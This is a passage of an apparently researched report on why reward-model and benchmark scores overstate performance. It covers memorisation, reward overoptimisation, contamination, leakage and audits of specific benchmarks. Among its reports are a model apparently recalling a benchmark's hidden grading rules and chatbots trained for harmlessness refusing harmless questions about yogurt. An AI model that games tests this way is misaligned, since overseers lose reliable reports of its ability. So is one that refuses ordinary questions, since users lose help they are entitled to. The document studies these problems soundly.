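PRISM users rated each answer from 1 to 100. When the models had trained on a pair, they picked the preferred answer more confidently the further apart its two ratings were. On held-out pairs, the size of the difference hardly mattered except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would memorise the difficult pairs and get the obvious ones right from general rules. Part of the result may come from their training method, which explicitly trained the models to score PRISM answers further apart when users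 had rated them further apart. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where they estimated the differences from other users' choices and did not use them in training. Such memorisation probably inflates a model's confidence more than its accuracy, since the model would often have got the easy pairs right anyway.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbots had written the answers. The reward models learned to favour the style of chatbots that users usually preferred. When such a chatbot's answer lost, the probability the models gave to the winning answer fell sharply on held-out pairs but only moderately on training pairs. The models had learned the general rule and memorised exceptions to it. Recognising familiar styles would raise their scores on a test set with answers from the same 21 chatbots, but it wouldn't help with a new chatbot. Because of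 this distribution shift, even an accurate score on PRISM could overstate how well the models would agree with people elsewhere.

In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics, and conclude that the models memorised this trait of the users. That is hard to reconcile with their design, because each model trained on about 80% of users, which would normally include most of the second wave. A pattern common to the whole wave should therefore have helped with its held-out members too. The models may instead have memorised individual users or pairs in a group whose choices were harder to predict.

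The experiment used three passes over the training data to encourage memorisation. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 65% after one pass to 63% after three for PRISM, and from 72% to 69% for Community Alignment. The extra passes also made the models' training scores less reliable.

The main experiment used a language model with one billion parameters and trained only a small add-on, equal to about 2% of that total. The researchers repeated a reduced version with a three-billion-parameter model to check whether size mattered. The values for individual pairs correlated strongly between the two sizes, and the same features predicted them. The larger model memorised slightly more but improved little on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues don't extend the result to models above ten billion parameters. Training all the parameters would probably increase memorisation, since earlier research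 found less of it with small add-ons.

### Two reward models from separate halves of the data

When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, it writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbot can therefore learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

Anthropic measured this drift without collecting new labels. The procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) has four steps:

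1. Split the human preference pairs into two halves.
2. Train one reward model on each half.
3. Train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, using only the first reward model's scores.
4. At regular intervals, score the chatbot's answers with both reward models and compare the averages.

The second reward model has no influence on the chatbot, so it serves as a test set. If the first model gives a higher average score, the chatbot has learned to exploit errors from the first half of the labels. Suppose the first model scores the trained chatbot 3 points above the original on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the second scores it 2 points above. The first would predict that people prefer the trained chatbot 95% of the time, and the second 88%.

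Anthropic trained chatbots of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, every chatbot learned from the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each learned from a reward model of its own size. Reward models of all seven sizes, trained on the second half of the data, then scored every chatbot.

The two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. With the largest reward models, the scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. Smaller reward models were easier to exploit. The developer sees the first model's score rise steadily and has no warning of when to stop trusting it.

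The gap between the two scores is probably smaller than the true overstatement. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who had mostly compared answers from similar chatbots, so the two reward models could easily make the same mistakes. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this and call comparisons by crowdworkers the more rigorous test.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a held-out reward model exposed an error in the reward model used for training. Chatbots trained on Anthropic's public preference data, with a high weight on harmlessness, refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out model gave them negative ones. If both models had been trained on halves of the same data, they might well have both scored the refusals positively.

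Two later studies repeated the split but replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps whichever of $n$ answers a reward model scores highest. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that the two reward models diverged little on Anthropic's data until $n$ was large, but diverged clearly on the Stanford Human Preferences data once $n$ reached about four. An amount of selection that is safe on one dataset can therefore be too much on another.

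*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 examples. Paired standard reward models diverged from each other much more than paired models with only 14 fitted coefficients, even when choosing among 256 answers. That result fits the theory of optimism, but two models can agree closely without either being accurate, as would two copies of a rule that always prefers the longer answer.

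### A "gold" model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced people with a fixed reward model to avoid uncertainty about what people prefer. This "gold" model was the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model, which could score any number of answers for almost no money.

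They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the original chatbot. For best-of-$n$ selection it is

$$KL=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing among 16 answers gives 1.8, and choosing among 1,000 gives 5.9. With $d=\sqrt{KL}$, these curves fitted the gain in the gold score:

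$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. In both curves, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$, the gain in gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is zero at twice that distance. If, for example, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, choosing the best of 16 answers improves the gold score by 0.99 standard deviations. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000.

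Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's comparisons in place of the gold score.

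The shape of the curves helps separate two causes of the overstatement. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores would produce an ordinary winner's curse, in which the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to distribution shift, in which heavy optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then reward answers that are far too long.

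Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell less under optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same pairs did not improve the gold score, but training once on four times as many pairs improved it substantially. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

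The gold model's labels are always consistent, whereas OpenAI's labellers disagreed with each other on 27% of pairs, so real preference training would probably need more labels to get the same result. The gold and proxy models were also all versions of GPT-3 and may have had more in common than a reward model has with people. The gold score treats InstructGPT's reward model as correct, so the experiment leaves out any error in how that model represents human preferences.

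### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case. Suppose the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a dataset compares $M$ pairs. The labels carry no information about answers outside the dataset, so the most anyone can do is pick the best of the answers in it. There are at most $2M$ of these, and a fraction $p$ of them suit any given prompt. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly, which limits the average gain to

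$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{KL,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $KL$ is the permitted divergence from the original chatbot. If $p$ is 1 and the divergence is not the limiting factor, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 pairs raises the limit by only 24%. Allowing more divergence without more data doesn't raise the limit, and it exposes the chatbot to more of the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 pairs and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy barely distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. The pattern persisted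 when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Two features of the design limit what a developer can learn from the results. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain from more data therefore includes the gain from more varied prompts. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak, but a developer has no gold model and would need fresh human labels to know when to stop optimising.

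### Repeated rounds of preference training

Developers can collect new preferences as the chatbot changes. Anthropic did this roughly every week in 2022, retraining its reward models on comparisons of the latest chatbots' answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance $d$, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by

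$$\beta d\log k$$

The second round adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$. New rounds reduce the loss from distribution shift, but under these assumptions they don't reduce the overstatement that comes from selecting on noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a seven-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the current chatbot wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new proxy learned from the labels, and reinforcement learning optimised the chatbot against the proxy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. For most methods, improvement slowed after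 three rounds, and some overstatement remained after four.

The best results came from training each proxy on the data from all rounds so far and restarting the chatbot from its original version each time. Proxies trained only on the latest round's data also did much better than the first proxy with no more labels, so that improvement must come from the labelled answers being more relevant. Pooling the rounds improved results further, probably because it gave the last proxy four times as many labels.

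Continuing from the previous round's chatbot was riskier, because new reward models often failed to repair a chatbot that had become over-optimised. Wolf and colleagues used small models, with 410 million parameters for the chatbot and at most 160 million for the proxy reward models, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Fresh labels don't help if the agreement score measures the wrong thing. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the dataset, which many developers would consider adequate. But when the judge picked its favourite of the four answers, it captured only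 21% of the possible gain. This recovery rate is

$$\frac{\text{judge's choice}-\text{random choice}}{\text{best choice}-\text{random choice}}$$

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

The two results are compatible because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts are easy and get four good answers, while others get four poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. A judge that gave all four answers the average reference score for their prompt would have a correlation of 0.90 and a recovery rate of zero.

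After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Within-prompt variation contributes only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47, because it is a small share of the total variation. Nobody fitted the judge to these scores, so overfitting did not inflate the 0.47, and a developer who tested the judge on another 5,000 prompts of the same kind would expect about the same correlation.

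Ties also made the choice harder. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave equal scores to two answers to the same prompt 67% of the time. Landesberg therefore asked it directly which of two answers was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which inflated the recovery rates. When the judge had scored two answers equally but their reference scores differed, it almost always picked one when asked directly, and was right 78.5% of the time. The improvement was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

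The usual accuracy score for reward models avoids part of this problem because it compares two answers to the same prompt. It can still overstate how well a model chooses if many of the test pairs are easy. Choosing among several answers that suit different tastes is harder. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases covering diverse preferences, and the best model picked the right answer only 49% of the time.

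## Rebuilt test sets and surveys of published results

Experiments with held-back preferences usually cover a few reward models from one laboratory. Some researchers have looked for overstatement across many systems by building new versions of well-known test sets and rescoring existing models on them. Others have checked published papers for mistakes that inflate scores. Most of this evidence concerns images, mathematics and medicine, where labels are more clear-cut than preferences.

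### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, while sampling error was only about one point either way.

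The ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

$$\text{new}=1.69\times\text{old}-72.7\%$$

The line predicts 79% for a model that scored 90% on the old test, and 93% for one that scored 98%. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Newer, more accurate models tended to lose less, whereas newer models should have lost the most if adaptive reuse had caused the drops. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to a distribution shift toward slightly harder images.

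They also showed how easily such a shift can arise. For ImageNet, they asked crowdworkers which candidate images belonged to a given category. When they kept the ten images per category that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test. When they instead chose images that workers had picked about as often as the old ones, it was 11.8 points lower. Both sets contained correctly labelled images from the same pool, so changing how they were chosen moved accuracy by about 14 points.

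A simple model in the same paper shows how harder images can explain the whole pattern, including why the best classifiers lost fewer percentage points. It assumes that each classifier has a skill and each image has a difficulty, with difficulties following a normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy should fall by the same amount when percentages are converted to standard deviations on a normal scale. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much less accurate one from 85.6% to 73.1%, and both falls equal 0.45 standard deviations.

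The fit is slightly worse on ImageNet, where AlexNet, an early neural network, fell by 0.31 and the best model by 0.36. The difference equals about 1.5 points of accuracy for the best model, so mild adaptive overfitting is possible. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

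Competitions on the website Kaggle largely avoid this uncertainty. Kaggle usually splits a competition's test cases at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission but their private score only at the end, so the gap between the two scores estimates how much adaptive reuse of the public cases inflates the public score. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Rebecca Roelofs and her colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

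In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average gaps lay between −2 and +2 points and were negative about as often as positive, as chance would produce. The most popular competition drew 35,247 submissions without a noticeable gap. In two of the four most popular competitions, the top tenth of submissions showed a gap of about one point, but in one of those two the private scores were higher. The gaps for top submissions differed from chance more than those for each team's first submission, which suggests some mild overfitting.

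Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its cases at random. The other four had small test sets: one had 90 public cases, one had 100 private cases, one had 209 private cases, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and her colleagues set these five aside as outliers, partly because the gaps shrank among the best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should be worst. But preference tests often resemble these outliers more than the large competitions, since they may contain a few hundred pairs, or thousands of pairs from a handful of annotators. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive reuse.

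Contests can also reuse small test sets heavily. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Scores on so few tasks are far noisier than those in Kaggle's largest competitions, so selecting models by these scores or adapting models to them can inflate results more.

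These results changed some experts' minds. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says its authors were "deeply surprised" that heavy reuse of benchmarks had done so little harm. However, the results cover only reuse for choosing and tuning models, not contamination, which became a bigger concern once developers trained language models on text from all over the internet.

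### Freshly written problems for language models

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for contamination with a new test set modelled on GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Human writers wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model. After checking the answers and matching the size of the numbers to GSM8k, the researchers kept 1,205 problems, which they called GSM1k.

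They tested in three ways whether the new problems were equally hard:

- Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.
- Two language models trained on text from before GSM8k's publication scored about the same on both sets.

In the second test, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.4 if the two results are independent, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. The third test is also weak, because models that old solve very few such problems.

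The largest drops were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. For a single model scoring 70%, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of nearly two points, so a three-point drop could be due to chance. A drop across a whole family is less likely to be. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to drop more (a correlation of 0.6), which suggests memorisation.

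Memorisation adds little to the score of a model that can solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues think this is why Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop on the new problems, since its smaller siblings were probably exposed to the same contamination. Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on them but still solved more than half.

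More recent models show larger drops, but on a less closely matched test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison included no model known not to have seen the originals.

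The same paper has more direct evidence about Kimi. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, requires a four-part harmony but does not specify each voice's range. When asked to list the task's instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact limits for all four voices, which appear only in the hidden grading code. An automatic judge found possible hidden rules in its ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Both models attempted the same tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference.

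### The 20-point drop on RewardBench 2

Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench. The new test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from conversations between people and chatbots that other benchmarks had not used.

The change in format could account for part of those 20 points, so they don't measure only optimism in the old scores. In most of the second version, the model has to pick the one correct answer from four instead of two, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If the four scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the correct answer will come first about 78% of the time. The new format would then lower this model's score by about 12 points, even if the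 old score wasn't optimistic and the questions were no harder.

The questions are also harder, with new sections on factual errors and very precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u". QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the best reward models, scored 95.8% on safety but only 37.2% on precise instructions. Many of the labels also reflect correctness instead of preference. In the factuality section, for example, two language models labeled answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers kept an answer only if both labels agreed.

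Malik and colleagues report a sign that models had adapted to the old test. Scores on the old and new versions correlated less for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which the team interprets as possible "metric capture" by the old version. But the outside models were more varied, and some were general chatbots acting as judges, so the lower correlation could have other causes.

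The new scores still predicted how well reward models chose the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models. They were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning, where reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good chatbots.

### How to separate difficulty from optimism

To measure optimism with a new test set, researchers need to know how much harder the new cases are, which they can estimate using a model that had no contact with the old test. In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 new ones. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 74%. GPT-4o-mini, which they treated as the clean model, fell from 84.5% to 81%. Difficulty therefore explains about 3.5 points of the memoriser's 26-point drop, and memorisation the other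 22.5, with a standard error of roughly six points.

A matched test of reward models could work as follows:

1. Collect new prompts from the source of the old ones, have the same chatbots answer them, and keep the old format.
2. Mix the new pairs with a random sample of the old pairs, and have the same annotators label all of them without knowing which are which.
3. Score reward models whose developers could have used the old test, and others that were finished before it was published.
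4. Subtract the average drop of the unexposed models from the average drop of the exposed ones.

If exposed models fall from 85% to 70% and unexposed ones from 75% to 66%, the estimated optimism is 15 minus 9, or 6 points. On the normal scale that fits the CIFAR-10 results, the estimate is 6.6 points. The choice of scale matters more when the two groups differ widely in accuracy, which is likely if the unexposed models are much older.

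Relabelling the old pairs is another way to check whether exposed models have fitted the noise in the old labels. They probably have if they agree with the old labels more than with the new ones, while unexposed models do not. Difficulty cannot explain this gap, because the prompts and answers are identical.

Benchmark makers could avoid most of this work by hiding a random half of the pairs from the start, as Kaggle does. The two halves would then differ only by chance, so no unexposed models would be needed. Each half would still need about 3,300 labeled pairs to give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point overstatement in one model with 75% accuracy.

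### Leakage in published research

Rebuilt test sets show how large overstatement can be on a few famous benchmarks. To find out how often studies make the mistakes that cause it, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews of research that used machine learning to support scientific claims, and found 294 affected papers in 17 fields (*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*). Their running list, on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reached 648 papers in 30 fields in its May 2024 update.

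They distinguish eight types of leakage. The examples here apply them to a preference model:

| Type of leakage | Example with a preference model |
|---|---|
| No test set | Reporting accuracy on the training pairs |
| Preparing training and test data together | Copying rare kinds of pairs to balance the data before splitting it |
| Selecting features on all the data | Using every label to find which features of an answer predict preference |
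| Duplicates | The same pair in both the training and the test set |
| Illegitimate features | Giving the model the annotator's written explanation of her choice |
| Temporal leakage | Training on this year's votes and testing on last year's |
| Dependence between training and test cases | Splitting pairs from one prompt between the two sets |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out pairs on which annotators disagreed |

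This definition of leakage covers more than optimism. A test set that leaves out the disputed pairs may give an accurate score for easy pairs, but users will also bring difficult ones, so the error comes from distribution shift. A model that relies on annotators' explanations would keep its high score on any number of new pairs with explanations, but it would fail in use because nobody would supply the explanations.

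Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors, so the total of 648 doesn't show how common leakage is. Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they checked. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two small reviews, and it exceeded half in 11 of the 20. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the affected papers; without it, the overall share is 48%. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate because most papers have never had such a check. Most reviews also covered only the papers and not the code, so they may have missed further errors.

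The total also doesn't show how much each error inflated a result. To measure this, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed studies that predict civil wars. Four of the 12 papers they reviewed had leakage, including all those that claimed complex models were far better than logistic regression. One group of researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used predictors that partly revealed the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

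A similar survey of brain research counted a narrower mistake. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 57 of them, or 42%, contained at least one circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to select what to measure and to measure it. For example, researchers might find the parts of the brain that responded most strongly to a task, then use the same scans to report how strongly those parts responded. This tends to overstate the response, an effect called the winner's curse. According to Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science* (2019), another 14% of the papers did not describe their analysis clearly enough to judge.

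Circular selection can also create an apparent improvement. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment. After the treatment, neurons that started low tend to rise and those that started high tend to fall, because the extreme first readings were partly due to chance. A developer would make the same mistake if she had annotators label each pair twice, selected the pairs where her reward model disagreed with the first labels, and treated its higher agreement with the second labels as progress.

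### Tuning and testing model judges

There seems to be no comparable count for reward models, or for language models that act as judges. Developers usually try out models, prompts and settings, choose a final version, score all the cases and then report how well the scores correlate with a reference, according to the literature review in *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026). If the reference labels also guided the choice of prompt, the reported correlation will be too high. *LLJ Cards* proposes that developers state how they created the test set, which versions they tried, the tuning results and when they stopped.

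The nearest available figure comes from software engineering. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) reviewed 286 papers and found that 46.5% at least partly reported prompt refinement. Readers can't tell whether the rest used their first prompt or refined it without reporting that.

Some researchers keep tuning and test labels apart, with varying precision. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a prompt for a DeepSeek judge on 540 human labels and then tested it on 108 others. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Kimi K3, with the same prompt, stayed at 0.71. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompt to DeepSeek's answers, so only DeepSeek's score could have benefited from adaptive reuse of the tuning labels. They chose Kimi as their main judge, and might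 have had less reason to do so without the held-out labels.

A separate test set can be too small to be informative. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled samples to improve a judge and 10 to test it, and reports that agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With so few samples, one or two could account for much of the change.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) did better, using 26 papers to refine prompts and an independent 125 to test how well a language model could extract information from papers. But it reported results only for questions on which the model's test accuracy exceeded 75%. This filter is sensible but introduces some selection. A question with a true accuracy of 72% would pass about a quarter of the time, and whenever it passed, its test score would overstate the model's accuracy.

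### What averages conceal about individual models

A small average overstatement can hide a large one in a particular model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which are language models before any training as chatbots, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a question. Some models reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. The researchers then recalculated every score, counting all leaked questions as wrong.

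| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

The average loss across models is 6.1 points, but ERNIE lost far more, and Hy3 and DeepSeek lost less. Averaging over benchmarks obscures just as much variation. MiMo's loss came mainly from programming, where its HumanEval score fell from 98.8% to 25.8%.

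These losses are upper limits on what the detected leaks added, because a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them. ERNIE reproduced 80% of the problems in GSM8k. Judging from its scores, it answered about 92% of those correctly and about 86% of the others. If the others are a fair comparison, leakage added only about five points to its GSM8k score, even though the recalculation removes 74. The true figure could be higher, since ERNIE may have trained on the other problems too without reproducing them in this test. ERNIE's fall from first place to last is also uncertain, because it would stay first if all four models could have solved two thirds of their leaked questions without having seen them.

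*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of Kaggle, identifies the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores and warns that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. The typical gap can still be near zero, but an entrant in one of those competitions would learn little from it.

A benchmark can rank models almost correctly and still put the wrong one first. Suppose it ranks 30 reward models, and contamination lifts the tenth-best model into first place while the others keep their order. The rank correlation between the reported and true rankings would still be 0.98, but a developer who picked the top-ranked model would get the tenth-best.

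## Audits of reward-model benchmarks and human-vote leaderboards

To find out why a particular model scored so well, auditors trace its score back through the training data, the test cases and the versions its developers tried. Average gaps on rebuilt test sets don't explain an individual model's score. Two well-known cases are the reward models of the Chinese company Skywork AI and the chatbot rankings on Chatbot Arena.

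### Skywork's first dataset and RewardBench

In September 2024, Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs selected from roughly 378,000 in seven public datasets. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8%, and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 92.5%. The RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 of its training prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark's (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*).

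These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a public dataset generated by Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B. The makers of such datasets give a model only the opening of a conversation, and the model generates a plausible user question and an answer. The RewardBench team suspects that Meta trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that Llama then reproduced them. RewardBench had also borrowed some prompts from collections based on popular training data, so the same text could have ended up in both datasets without anyone copying the benchmark. Liu and colleagues say the root cause remains unclear.

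They removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 pairs in total, and retrained both models. The average scores on RewardBench rose slightly:

| Model and training data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original data | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, cleaned data | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
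| 27 billion parameters, original data | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27 billion parameters, cleaned data | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Cleaning should have lowered the scores if the overlap had inflated them, but they rose. The rise is too small to show that cleaning helped. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the benchmark's developers estimate that technical settings alone cause an unavoidable error of 1–3% in most accuracy results. One reward model scored 76.4% on 985 pairs when the software processed them one at a time and 77.6% in batches of 20. The retraining therefore makes a large inflation unlikely but can't rule out inflation of about a point.

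A small effect is plausible because only the prompts overlapped. Llama generated the answers in Magpie Ultra and another reward model, ArmoRM, ranked them, so Magpie Ultra did not bring RewardBench's own answers or labels into the training data. By Efron's covariance formula, optimism arises only if the test labels influence the predictions. Preference 700K, an older dataset, contained 15,349 matching prompts, nearly three times as many as Skywork's, yet models of the same two sizes trained on it scored only 86.9% and 88.1%. The datasets differ in many other ways, but the number of overlapping prompts is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

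Selection may have mattered more than the overlap. Liu and colleagues compared eight training formulas by their RewardBench scores and released the highest-scoring model. This probably inflated the result very little, since the winner was the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which they might well have used anyway. After the release, they filtered the data further, then restored some of the discarded pairs. The scores rose to 96.8% and 95.5%, three points above the original models. If RewardBench scores guided those changes, this was adaptive reuse of the benchmark. They did not release the new models and acknowledged that the high scores might reflect overfitting.

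### Matching runs of words

The RewardBench team's cleaning script flags a training prompt that shares an n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive words) of 7 to 13 words with a benchmark prompt. Unrelated prompts rarely share runs this long by chance, although two could share a stock eight-word opening such as "Write a short story about a man who".

This search for matching seven-word runs can miss paraphrases. Replacing the seventh and fourteenth words of a 20-word prompt leaves three stretches of six original words, so no seven-word run matches, even if the meaning is unchanged. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that a language model can easily rephrase a whole prompt. He adds that matching can also miss a multiple-choice question if its options are shuffled or labelled "a." instead of "A)".

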